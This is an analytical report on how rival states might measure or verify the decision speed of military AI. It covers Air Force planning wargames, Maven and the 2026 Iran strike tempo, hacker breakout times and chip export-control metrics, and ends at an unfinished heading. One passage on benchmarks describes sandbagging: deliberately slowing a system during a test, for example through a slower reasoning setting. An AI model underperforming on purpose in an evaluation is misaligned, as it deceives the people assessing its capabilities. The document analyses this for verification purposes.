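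Officials and reporters have given very different figures for how much faster the software was. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team in charge of the trials, said "sixteen-fold" in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). Major General Robert Claude, the source of the 400-fold claim, said people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and AI produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports that he compared ten seconds for AI with 16 minutes for people for a single plan.

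| Comparison | People | AI tools | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohlund's figure, in DefenseScoop | not given | not given | 16 |
| One plan, in Air & Space Forces Magazine | 16 minutes | 10 seconds | 96 |
| Whole set of plans, from the times in Breaking Defense | 16 minutes for 3 | 8 seconds for 10 | 120 |
| Average per plan, in Breaking Defense | 5 minutes 20 seconds | 0.8 seconds | 400 |

All four ratios describe the same trial, but the highest is 25 times the lowest. The 400-fold figure compares throughput, and the third row would be more useful to an officer who needs one good plan. Ohlund didn't explain his lower ratio, but it may include time that officers spent working with the tools.

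Accounts of the software's quality also differed. The Department of War described its accuracy as on par with people's, while Claude warned that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". One flawed plan used infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. Both descriptions could be right if the officers also made many mistakes. The problems were partly due to the test data. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* (2025), in some of the experiments the Air Force hadn't given the software any information about the weather, which a person would consider automatically. For one company, fixing a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%.

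In DASH 3, in September 2025, people and AI systems produced complete plans, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. Six companies and one military team again supplied the software, and the operators came from the United States, Canada and Britain. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that the AI systems produced plans in under one minute, while people typically took around 19 minutes. It also reports that judges considered 97% of the best system's plans viable, against 48% of the human ones.

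Ohlund summed up the gain as "up to 90% faster", which doesn't match those times. Going from 19 minutes to one minute saves about 95% of the time, whereas a 90% saving would leave 1.9 minutes. If "90% faster" means working at 1.9 times the speed, the AI would have needed ten minutes. The mismatch is odder because "up to" should mean the best case. The percentage may just be a cautious round number, but the times are a better guide.

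The comparison of 97% with 48% also sets the best of several AI systems against typical human performance. A fairer comparison would use the average system's score or the best human crew's, but Henley gives neither. Henley also doesn't mention how many plans the judges scored. If they scored 25 human plans and passed 12, the true human rate could plausibly be from 30% to 67%. With 250 plans, the range would narrow to between 42% and 54%.

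All the organisers belonged to the military that hopes to use this software. Ohlund's team led the trial with the Air Force Research Laboratory, the Space Force and the 805th Combat Training Squadron, which also entered its own software team. Henley works in public affairs for the squadron's parent wing. The numbers may still be right, but a rival government would hardly accept them as a neutral measurement. The organisers weren't really trying to provide one. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who then commanded the squadron, told DefenseScoop that the aim was to show that the process had improved, rather than that one company's tool was better than another's.

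Ohlund acknowledged the limits of DASH 3 in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the officers under stress and gave them unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and many of the people forgot or misremembered parts of it. The company behind the 97% result had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its software to read, and the one-minute figure presumably excludes that work. The simulation couldn't fully handle weather, so staff announced closed airfields and delays by hand. Ohlund didn't consider any of the six companies' tools ready for operational use.

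Most of these conditions probably made the people perform worse than they would in their normal jobs. An experienced crew using its own data might well beat 48%. But it would have to work 19 times faster to match the AI's time, and better conditions alone seem unlikely to make it that fast.

### Counting only viable plans

A plan that can't work saves nobody any time, so it makes sense to ask how long each side takes to produce a viable one. Let *t* be the time for one plan and *p* the chance that it is viable. If each plan is an independent attempt, a planner needs 1/*p* attempts on average. So

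average time per viable plan = *t* / *p*

This quality-adjusted time is 19/0.48, or about 40 minutes, for the people in DASH 3 and 1/0.97, or just over one minute, for the best AI system. The adjustment doubles the AI's advantage from 19-fold to about 38-fold.

The formula assumes that someone can recognise a viable plan instantly. Claude expects people to keep checking AI plans for the foreseeable future, and the mistakes in DASH 2 were subtle. If checking takes *c* minutes per plan, the average becomes (*t* + *c*)/*p*. With five minutes of checking, people need 24/0.48 = 50 minutes and the AI needs 6/0.97 ≈ 6.2 minutes. The AI is now only about eight times faster, because checking takes up most of its time.

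A very fast system can be slower than people if its output is poor. Suppose a tool drafts a plan in ten seconds, but only one plan in 20 is viable. With the same five-minute check of each plan, getting a viable one takes about 103 minutes on average, twice as long as the human planners need.

The assumption of independent attempts is also doubtful. An officer who doesn't understand electronic warfare will probably make the same mistake in the second plan as in the first. Software with no weather data will keep proposing infrared weapons under cloud, however many plans it writes. A tool with a 70% success rate might have a 70% chance of solving each problem, or it might always solve seven problems out of ten and never solve the other three. The formula gives the same answer for both tools, but retrying only helps the first.

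The formula also leaves out the harm from a bad plan that goes undetected, which in a war could be much worse than losing a few minutes. For a treaty, the MLPerf approach of setting a minimum quality and comparing the times only of those who reach it looks safer. Under a 90% minimum, the human planners in DASH 3 would have had no qualifying time.

### From one step to the whole operation

DASH 3 timed only one step of an operation. In a hypothetical strike, detection takes 5 minutes, identification 10, planning 19, approval 5 and the flight to the target 20, for a total of 59 minutes. If AI cuts planning to one minute, planning becomes 19 times faster, but the total falls to 41 minutes, so the whole operation is only about 1.4 times faster. Instant planning would save just one more minute, because the other steps still take 40.

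Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law. If a step takes up a share *f* of the total time and becomes *k* times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

times faster. Here *f* is 19/59, or 0.32, and however large *k* becomes, the result can't exceed about 1.5. A state that wants to go much faster has to shorten several steps.

The Air Force tried this in May 2026 with a larger trial called MASH, which linked AI tools for three consecutive decisions: what action to take against a target, which weapon to use and how to build the full plan. A week earlier, one participant, Captain Adam Sochia, had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single tasking. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* reports that, with the tools, Sochia's team could finish five or six in that time, or about one every ten minutes.

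This is a big improvement, but far smaller than most of the ratios from DASH 2, probably in large part because people still had to use the tools and choose between the options. The figure is one captain's estimate, and Ohlund described the data analysis as "ongoing" in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). But the Air Force does seem to collect the detailed timings needed for a proper comparison. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes laboratory software at a later DASH event that immediately showed operators and companies the measurements from each run, but it doesn't give any of the numbers.

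Even in MASH, the result was a set of options for someone else to act on. An air battle manager has no authority to order a cyberattack or an action in space, as Ohlund pointed out, and has to pass the option to a commander who does.

### How a slower machine can belong to a faster force

Human approval time can change which of two states is faster. Suppose state A's software takes 10 seconds to recommend a response to an incoming attack, and an officer then takes 300 seconds to approve it. State B's software takes 60 seconds, and B lets it act without approval. A's software is faster, but B responds in 60 seconds while A takes 310.

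| | With 300 seconds of approval | Without approval |
|---|---|---|
| State A | 310 seconds (current practice) | 10 seconds |
| State B | 360 seconds | 60 seconds (current practice) |

A's government could reverse this overnight by ordering its officers to let the software act alone. A would then respond in 10 seconds, 50 seconds faster than B. B could not speed up in the same way, because it has no approval step left to remove. So although B is faster today, it may have more reason to worry than A does.

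A useful test would therefore time each system with and without human approval and score the quality of its recommendations in both cases. Suppose A's officers correctly reject three in ten recommendations. Without those officers, A's force would respond in 10 seconds but be wrong 30% of the time. A's leaders might reasonably refuse that risk in peacetime but accept it if they thought missiles were on the way.

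### Could rivals share a benchmark?

In principle, two rival states could agree on a common test and each run it on its own systems. Commercial rivals already do this. Fourteen organisations entered the first round of MLPerf's main test in 2019, and automatic audits cleared 595 of the more than 600 results. But a state facing possible limits on its AI might prefer its systems to look slow, whereas companies want theirs to look fast to help sell their products.

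Negotiators would probably argue first about which tasks to include, much as companies choose which MLPerf tests to enter. In the 2026 MLPerf round, only Nvidia submitted results for all the new models and scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*. What counts as fast also varies enormously between tasks. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a US Army planning tool for small infantry units, which counts as viable if it returns a result within six hours. That is 360 times as long as the AI systems in DASH 3 took, but it may still be quick enough for a platoon leader who has all night to plan. A rival would learn almost nothing from a score that averaged the two tasks. It would be better to test each dangerous task separately, such as responding to an apparent missile attack, but those are the tasks governments would least like to demonstrate to a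 rival.

Deliberate underperformance, which AI researchers often call sandbagging, is a more basic problem. A state could add a delay to its software, run it on fewer chips or send its least experienced officers to the test. It might not have to alter the software. One of the language models in the current MLPerf tests has low, medium and high settings for how much reasoning it does, which the user selects with a written instruction. A state could use the slower, high setting in the test and the low one in a war.

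MLPerf's safeguards are mostly meant to prevent companies from making a system look faster than it is, rather than slower. The automotive rules forbid companies to retrain the model, store answers in advance or prepare the data in ways that exploit the test. For the language model, MLCommons checks that the system stays accurate during the speed run and that the average length of its answers is within 10% of normal. The length check would also catch a system that wasted time by padding its answers, but a system that waited before replying would pass both checks and get a worse score.

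A timed test shows only that a state can act at least as fast as it did during the test. This makes a joint benchmark better suited to deterrence than to reassurance. A government could prove to rivals that it can respond to an attack within a minute by doing so in a test. Taking ten minutes, however, would be weak evidence that it needs that long, unless it also let rivals inspect its software and logs.

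Secrecy would weaken the results further. DASH used unclassified approximations of real weapons data because getting new software approved for classified networks might have taken months, even within a single country. Two rivals would surely have to use invented weapons and maps. Preparation would then matter a great deal, as it did for the company that reformatted the briefing in DASH 3. A state that spent a month adapting its software to the invented data could beat one that hadn't, but that result would be weak evidence of which state would be faster with its own data in a war. The states could ban such preparation, as MLPerf does, but they would struggle to enforce the ban without reading each other's code.

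Any result would also go out of date quickly. Nvidia reports that better software made one of its systems run a language model 2.7 times faster than it had six months earlier on the same hardware. That figure measures throughput, and latency may not have improved as much. Still, a state that passed a test in January could have a far faster system by July without buying new chips, and the programmers in DASH needed only two weeks to write their tools. Retesting after every update would be very intrusive, but if tests were annual, the parties would be relying on old results most of the time.

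Rivals could benefit from a more modest agreement that set the rules of a test without requiring them to exchange scores. They would agree on when the clock starts and stops, what share of cases must meet a time limit and what counts as a viable plan. Each government could then time its own systems in private and estimate the speed of its rival's from intelligence, much as governments made their own estimates of Iran's breakout time. They might still disagree about the numbers, but they would share a definition of what it means for a system to finish in one minute.

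## Estimating speed from military operations

A government that can't test a rival's AI can try to estimate its speed from the rival's military operations. It can count the targets that officials report, look for damage in satellite images and study the traces that hackers leave on computer networks. The US bombing of Iran in 2026 is a useful case because US forces hit targets at a very high rate and officials openly credited AI with helping, although a high strike rate doesn't necessarily come from fast software.

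### What Maven does

The Maven Smart System shows data from many sensors on a single map. CSIS, a Washington research institute, explains in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that image-recognition software draws a yellow box around each possible target in live drone or satellite video. The user picks one, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result, all in the same program. Since late 2024 Maven has also included a language model. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how commanders can ask it for lists of radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance, and get new lists within minutes of an attack.

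Much of the time Maven saves is time analysts used to spend gathering data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, said in March 2026 that analysts had spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If those figures were exact, a program that gathered all the data instantly would let them analyse 33 times as much without thinking any faster. The figures are surely rough, but they help explain how Maven could make a headquarters much more productive.

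### The 2026 Iran campaign

The campaign began on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by the White House's count, more than 13,000 in 38 days. That is an average of about 342 a day, or about 324 without the first day, so US forces struck targets about three times as fast on the first day as they did afterwards.

The software almost certainly did not become three times slower overnight. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the opening attack resulted from "months, and in some cases, years" of planning, according to the Department of War's *Hegseth Says 'Epic Fury' Goals in Iran Are 'Laser-Focused'* (2026). Mark Cancian of CSIS told CNN's Britzky that Central Command had kept a list of Iranian targets for decades (*Hegseth has repeatedly said the US is upping the frequency*). Staff had presumably prepared many of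 the first day's targets well before Maven had its current capabilities.

A prepared target list can completely hide the software's speed. Suppose a force has 3,000 targets ready and can strike 500 a day. For the first six days it will hit 500 a day whether its software finds five new targets daily or 5,000. After that, the software's speed affects the tempo only if it finds fewer than 500 a day.

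The actual pace in Iran rose and then fell. From official totals, Britzky calculated about 250 targets on 2 March, 450 on 3 March, an average of 666 a day from 6 to 9 March, and 250 a day from 12 to 16 March. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* attributes much of this to weapons and air defences. At first the United States probably wanted to save its scarce long-range missiles, which cost around $3.5 million each. Once Iran's air defences had weakened, US aircraft could fly closer and drop guided bombs costing under $100,000. At one weapon per target, hitting 300 targets would cost about $1 billion with the missiles and under $30 million with the bombs.

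After the tenth day the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. Aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest. CSIS also thinks the original target list was running out and that finding and checking new targets took time. If so, Maven's speed may have mattered more in the later weeks than on the first day. An outsider couldn't tell how much of the slowdown came from tired crews and how much from a shortage of targets.

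### Comparing campaigns

Early in the war, *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), by the civilian harm monitor Airwars, compared the campaign with earlier ones and concluded that the United States and Israel were hitting more targets per day than in any other campaign in recent decades. The table adds the White House's later total to the figures Airwars collected.

| Campaign | Attacker | Targets reported | Period | Average per day |
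|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2026 | US and Israel | about 4,000 | first 4 days | 1,000 |
| Iran, 2026 | US | 13,000 | 38 days | 342 |
| Lebanon, 2024 | Israel | 1,600 | first day | 1,600 |
| Lebanon, 2024 | Israel | 12,500 | about 2 months | about 200 |
| Gaza, 2023 | Israel | 11,000 | 23 days | 478 |
| Iran, 2025 | Israel | 900 | 12 days | 75 |
| Yemen, 2025 | US | 1,000 | 52 days | 19 |
| Iraq, 1991 | US | 150 | opening strikes | not given |

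The ranking depends on the period chosen and whose targets are counted. Airwars found that Israel hit about half as many targets in four average days in Gaza as the United States and Israel together hit in the first four days in Iran. This describes the two wars fairly, but it compares one air force with two. The United States alone reported just over 2,000 targets in those four days, compared with about 1,900 for Israel in Gaza.

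Israel also struck about 600 more targets on its first day in Lebanon than the US did on its first day in Iran. Israel's Lebanon figure was higher than the combined US and Israeli total for the first day in Iran by Airwars's count, but lower by CSIS's. Airwars puts Israel's share of that total at 500 targets, for a total of about 1,500, while CSIS puts it at 750, for about 1,750.

Comparing each country with itself is more revealing. Israel hit 1,600 targets in a day in Lebanon in 2024 and averaged 75 a day in Iran nine months later. Its software is unlikely to have become 21 times slower, but Iran is many hundreds of kilometres farther from Israel than Lebanon is. The US daily average was 18 times higher in Iran in 2026 than in Yemen in 2025, although Central Command had been using Maven since at least 2024. Maven improved between the two campaigns, but the United States also sent far more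 aircraft and ships to Iran, against a much larger enemy.

Targets, strikes and munitions are also different units, since one strike can involve several bombs and one target can take several strikes. In the first six days of the campaign in Iran, the Israeli military reported 2,500 strikes and more than 5,000 bombs, while Airwars estimated that it was hitting about 500 targets a day. A government could make its operations look faster by reporting bombs or more restrained by reporting targets.

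Even the busiest day of the war depends on the unit counted. The US military counted the most targets on the first day, but ACLED, a non-profit that records political violence, counted the most "strike events" by US and Israeli forces on 6 April, with 132. ACLED can treat a whole series of strikes as one event. Arab News' *Iran, Lebanon bore brunt of missiles and drones launched during war* (2026) gives ACLED's total for all sides as at least 7,700, well below the 13,000 targets that the United States alone reported.

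High tempo is arguably still a sign of AI. Airwars points out that before October 2023, air forces rarely reported more than 250 targets in a day. The Israeli magazine +972 found that the Israeli Air Force used to run out of targets with military value at a pace of 100 to 200 a day, until an AI system called Habsora began suggesting new ones much faster. This suggests that AI can help a force keep up a high tempo for longer, but the number of targets per day doesn't show how fast the software is.

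An observer would learn more from targets that nobody could have planned for. When a crew drives a missile launcher into the open and fires, satellites can detect the launch, and other sensors may later detect the launcher exploding. The time between the launch and the explosion is an end-to-end time for striking one unexpected target. Iran presumably knows many such intervals from launchers it has lost. However, a short interval may only mean that an armed drone was already overhead, and none of the intervals would show how much time went to software, human approval and flight.

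### The tenfold claim and the 20-person cell

CSIS describes the first day's 1,000 targets as "a tenfold increase over what was possible" before Maven. It also relays a claim from Manson's book on the project, in which an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency credited image recognition with a tenfold gain in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold gain. According to an article on techyes, an official told Manson that the United States had gone from hitting fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and then up to 5,000.

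US forces never reported hitting anything close to 5,000 targets in a day, so GZERO Media's description of the figure as the number of targets Maven could process makes more sense. The starting point of under 100 targets also looks too low for what US forces could hit without Maven, because they began the 1991 Gulf War by striking 150.

Admiral Cooper's comparison implies a much smaller gain than the official's tenfold figure. Cooper called the first day in Iran nearly "double the scale" of the first day of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Maven did not exist. Scale may mean firepower rather than targets, so the comparison doesn't disprove a tenfold gain, but it makes one hard to believe for the force as a whole. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the first day's total "doesn't have to be because of AI". The official may well be right about one step,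 such as finding vehicles in video, but outsiders can't check this without knowing the task and timings behind the figure.

The claim that 20 people with Maven can do the work of 2,000 has a clearer source, *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024). It studied how the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed Maven through exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which progressed from simple simulations to firing live rounds at practice targets. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one exercise in June 2023. The study reports that the Maven team matched the performance of a cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war.

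That is a saving in labour rather than time. Probasco gives no times for either cell, because the details were too sensitive to publish, and doesn't say how performance was judged. The 2003 cell also dealt with real enemies and real aircraft, conditions that are hard to reproduce in an exercise.

Saving labour can still increase throughput. An army with 2,000 trained people could in principle run 100 such cells at once and handle up to 100 times as many targets, even if each target took just as long. It would then need enough aircraft and artillery to strike them. A rival may worry more that a country with few trained analysts could now run a targeting operation that only the United States could staff in 2003.

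### Tempo and accuracy

The first day's total of more than 1,000 targets presumably includes the missile strike on the school in Minab, but the number does not show that anything went wrong. It is still unclear whether AI contributed to that strike. Klare cites officials who told *The New York Times* in March that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress were still asking the Pentagon to publish its findings in July. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review who listed overreliance on AI as one contributing factor, along with outdated satellite images and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises that investigation, but its headline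 overstates the findings.

Airwars' figures give little reason to treat tempo as a guide to civilian harm. In Yemen in 2025, US forces hit about 19 targets a day and killed at least 258 civilians, roughly one for every four targets. On the first day in Lebanon in 2024, Israel hit 1,600 targets and likely killed at least 271 civilians, roughly one for every six. These are minimum counts from very different places, so they don't show that faster campaigns are safer. Airwars stresses the type of target, the quality of the intelligence and how many people live nearby.

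Subtracting wrong targets from the tempo wouldn't help much. Suppose one force hits 1,000 targets a day and 5% are wrong, while another hits 300 and 1% are wrong. Counting only correct targets gives 950 and 297, so the first force still looks about three times as fast. But it also hits 50 wrong targets a day, compared with three for the other. Any comparison of tempo would need to report errors separately, but the White House has acknowledged none and maintains that all 13,000 targets were legitimate.

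### Timing state hackers

Cyberattacks allow a more direct measurement. An intruder usually gets into one machine first, then looks for passwords and moves on to others. Security firms call the time from first access to the first move to another machine "breakout time" (unrelated to the nuclear term). A firm with monitoring software on the victim's network can record both events.

In 2019 the US security firm CrowdStrike used breakout time to rank countries. CrowdStrike's *First-Ever Adversary Ranking in 2019 Global Threat Report* (2019) explains the method, and OODA Loop's *Russian State-Sponsored Hackers Are Fastest* gives approximate times for the groups that ranked behind Russia.

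| Group | Average breakout time, 2018 |
|---|---|
| Russia | 18 minutes 49 seconds |
| North Korea | about 2 hours 20 minutes |
| China | about 4 hours |
| Iran | more than 5 hours |
| Criminal groups | more than 9 hours |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they predate the language models hackers use today. The ranking also had no category for the United States or its allies. CrowdStrike had data on more than 30,000 breach attempts, but it averaged only the intrusions in which it saw the intruder move to another machine and could identify who was responsible. The firm accepted that other data might give different times, according to Dark Reading's *Russia*.

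Breakout time depends on the victim as well as the attacker. CrowdStrike acknowledged this but expected the differences to even out, because every group attacked many industries and regions. They would even out only if the groups chose similar victims. If Russian hackers mostly attacked poorly defended offices and Chinese hackers mostly attacked well-defended technology companies, Russia would look faster even if both were equally skilled. The average breakout time for all intruders rose by about two hours between 2017 and 2018, to 4 hours 37 minutes, according to CFR, a US foreign policy institute. Hackers probably didn't become that much slower in a year, so a change in the mix of attackers and victims seems more likely.

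Spies may have no reason to hurry, although CFR's commentary called China "embarrassingly slow". *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, reports that criminals try to be fast while espionage groups try to stay hidden (Kutscher, 2026). In the espionage cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median intruder went undetected for 122 days. A spy who plans to stay for months gains little by moving in 20 minutes instead of four hours, and the faster move might set off an alarm.

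CrowdStrike's latest averages cover only criminals. According to its *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), their average breakout time fell from 98 minutes in 2021 to 48 in 2024 and 29 in 2025, with a fastest case of 27 seconds. *Speed Wins When Identity Fails* (Feminella and Keyes, 2026), a report for the security firm ReliaQuest, found an average of 34 minutes and a fastest case of four minutes in 2025. The averages are close, but the fastest cases differ by a factor of nine, so a single fastest case is a poor basis for comparison.

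CrowdStrike attributes much of the acceleration to AI, but Kutscher doesn't regard the breaches of 2025 as the direct result of AI. The acceleration has other possible explanations. Feminella and Keyes found that in 47% of incidents the attackers already had high-level access when they entered, so they could skip a slow step. Criminals also prepare more. One group often breaks in and hands the access to another, and Mandiant found that the median time for this hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the original break-in, so, as with the prepared targets in Iran, much of the work is done before the measured period begins.

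CrowdStrike's newest figure for states comes from its *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), which describes two China-linked groups that launched attacks within 24 hours of the public disclosure of a serious software flaw. The company's announcement, CrowdStrike (2026), instead counts the 24 hours from the publication of code showing how to exploit a flaw. Disclosure and working code can come days apart. Neither version is comparable with the four hours in the 2019 ranking, which were counted from the moment the hackers broke in.

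More automation may make such comparisons even harder. CrowdStrike warns that automation "increasingly obscures the human behind the attack". Analysts identify hackers partly by their habits, such as the tools they prefer and the mistakes they repeat, and attacks carried out by an AI agent may contain fewer of these clues. The attacks in which a state relied most on AI could then be the most likely to be missing from its average.

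## Computing capacity as a substitute for speed

A government that can't measure the speed of a rival's AI might try to limit the chips it runs on. Chips are physical objects, so inspectors could count them, much as they counted Iran's centrifuges. Only a few companies design the advanced ones, and even fewer factories can make them. A building full of them needs cooling equipment large enough to see in satellite images.

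*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how states could check compliance with rules on computing that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, a scale that exempts smaller users. The paper also points out that a state could verify that a rival had trained a model with fewer than a given number of operations and still not know whether the limit made anyone safer. A chip limit meant to restrain speed has the same problem, because extra chips increase throughput much more reliably than they reduce latency.

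### From chips to text

Maven has included language models since late 2024. These models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model calculates which token should come next, adds it to the text and repeats. It normally can't start on the tenth token until it has the ninth, so a long answer takes a while even on very powerful hardware.

A model consists mostly of numbers called parameters. The chips keep these in memory and have to read them again for each new token. When the model is serving one user, this reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic, which gives a lower limit on latency:

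time per token ≥ bytes read per token / memory bandwidth

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chips can move data from memory to their processors. The arithmetic sets a separate limit on throughput:

tokens per second, for all users together ≤ usable operations per second / operations per token

"Usable" matters here because chips rarely reach their advertised peak.

If a model has 100 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, the chips have to read 100 GB per token. If their combined bandwidth is 40 TB/s, this takes 2.5 milliseconds, so one stream of text can run at up to 400 tokens a second. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so a token needs around 2 × 10^11 operations. Chips with 3.2 × 10^15 usable operations per second could then produce 16,000 tokens a second in total, enough for 40 streams at full speed. They can serve all 40 with a single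 reading of the parameters, because they use each parameter for every stream before moving on.

Real systems fall short of both limits, partly because the chips must also store and read a record of each conversation. But the example shows how little one user gets from that capacity. An officer who asks for a 400-token recommendation waits at least one second. If the model first works through 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the officer waits at least 26 seconds, while the same chips may be serving 39 other people.

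### When more chips help

If the army buys a second set of identical chips and loads another copy of the model, it can run 80 streams. Each stream still produces 400 tokens a second, so the officer still waits 26 seconds.

The engineers could instead split one copy of the model across both sets. Each set would read only half the parameters, which takes 1.25 milliseconds, but the sets would have to exchange results for every token. If the exchange adds one millisecond, a token takes 2.25 milliseconds and the stream runs at 444 tokens a second, an 11% gain from doubling the chips. With ten sets and the same delay, the speed would reach 800 tokens a second, and the delay would keep it below 1,000 however many chips were added.

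The links between chips therefore matter as much as the number of chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* describes a system of 384 linked Ascend 910C chips built by the Chinese company Huawei. Each chip had about a third of the processing power of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, but the whole system had almost twice the processing power of Nvidia's 72-chip system of the time and 2.1 times its memory bandwidth. By the first formula, a single stream spread across the whole Huawei system could run up to 2.1 times as fast as on Nvidia's. Communication among the 384 chips would reduce that lead and might well erase it, and these figures are specifications, not measured response times. Still, a country with weaker chips doesn't necessarily get slower answers.

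Capacity also matters when users have to queue. Suppose 400 officers ask for a 4,000-token plan at the same moment. Each plan takes ten seconds, and the original chips can write 40 at once, so the last officers get theirs after 100 seconds. With ten times as many chips, everyone has a plan after ten seconds, and adding more chips saves no further time.

The best argument for counting chips is probably that a large attack could produce far more work than a headquarters can handle at once, and the side with spare computing capacity would then respond sooner. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said his biggest fear is whether the department can keep up with its own demand for computing. But a rival would have to know the workload as well as the number of chips to tell whether users were waiting for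 results.

### How export controls rate computers

The United States has rated computers for export control since 1991 and has changed its method several times. *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, says that a good rating should be easy to work out, independent of software, open to government audit and a single number. Parties to a treaty would want much the same. These criteria almost rule out timing a computer on real tasks, since the result would depend on the software.

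| Measure | Introduced | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP) | 1991 | For each processor, operations per second × (1/3 + word length in bits/96), then a discounted sum over processors |
| Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) | 2006 | Sum over processors of 64-bit operations per second × 0.9 for vector processors or 0.3 for others |
| Total processing performance (TPP) | 2023 | Trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits |
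| Performance density | 2023 | TPP / chip area in square millimetres |
| Total DRAM bandwidth | 2026 | Gigabytes per second between a chip and its memory |

CTP counted a 64-bit operation fully and a 32-bit operation as two-thirds of one. By 2005 the formula no longer ranked machines properly. It overstated the performance of computers built from ordinary processors compared with vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a long list of numbers at once. Some calculations also required manufacturers' secrets, and even with those, experts disagreed about the answer. The United States and Japan proposed APP, and the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, accepted it unanimously.

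APP corrected the ranking by weighting the two kinds of machine at 0.9 and 0.3, based on how much of their peak performance they reached in practice. The score also depended heavily on the type of network. A server with four 2.6 GHz processors scored 0.00624 weighted teraflops, and a cluster of 1,024 such servers connected by ordinary Ethernet scored the same. A Cray XT3 supercomputer with the same number of equally fast processors as the cluster scored 6.39, or 1,024 times as much, because it had a specially designed network.

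This made some sense because a fast network lets processors work together on one problem, while a slow one is better suited to many separate jobs. But the Ethernet cluster's extra throughput added nothing to its APP score. Any chip that couldn't do 64-bit arithmetic also scored zero, no matter how good it was at the 8-bit arithmetic that AI models often use now.

The modern AI controls, which began in October 2022, covered chips that passed both a threshold for processing power and a threshold of 600 GB/s for the speed of links to other chips. Nvidia then made versions for China with slower links and most of the processing power intact. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) simplified the calculation and removed the link-speed threshold. The new test covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and smaller chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density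 was high enough. Without the density test, a buyer could have assembled a powerful system from many small chips.

For example, Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick for AI chips, can do nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying that by eight bits gives a TPP of about 15,800. A chip that did half as many operations per second, but with 16-bit numbers, would have the same TPP. Dividing the H100's TPP by its area of roughly 814 square millimetres gives a performance density of about 19.

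None of these measures included memory bandwidth, which limits the speed of a single stream. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added it. Since January 2026, BIS has considered exports to China case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. Nvidia's H200 qualifies. An independent American laboratory must confirm the specifications before each shipment, though it may test a sample of the chips. The total TPP of a product sent to China also can't exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to US customers.

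The newest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers chips that Chinese companies use remotely. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around export restrictions. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). That is equivalent to about 760 H100s. The same rule also formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025.

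The November rule counts data centres that share work over a network as one. In 2006, BIS did not combine the capacity of servers linked by an ordinary network, even if they were in the same room, but it now combines the capacity of separate buildings. The combined figure is a better guide to how much AI a customer can run, but a worse guide to how fast a single answer will arrive, because a link between distant buildings is usually too slow to divide the work of producing one answer.

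Twelve million TPP would also be enough to run many fast streams in a headquarters. Seven chips just under the January limits would have more than the 40 TB/s of bandwidth in the earlier example, and their combined TPP would be less than 147,000, about 1.2% of the threshold. A customer could have about 80 such sets without crossing the threshold. At the theoretical limits, these would run 3,200 streams at 400 tokens a second each.

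The 2006 guide also covered computers that could change speed. If a machine had several modes, BIS rated it in the fastest one. But if only the manufacturer could unlock extra speed, BIS rated the machine as shipped. A treaty could borrow the first rule, but the second would be useless against a state that makes its own chips, because that state could unlock the extra speed whenever it liked.

### Comparing the United States and China

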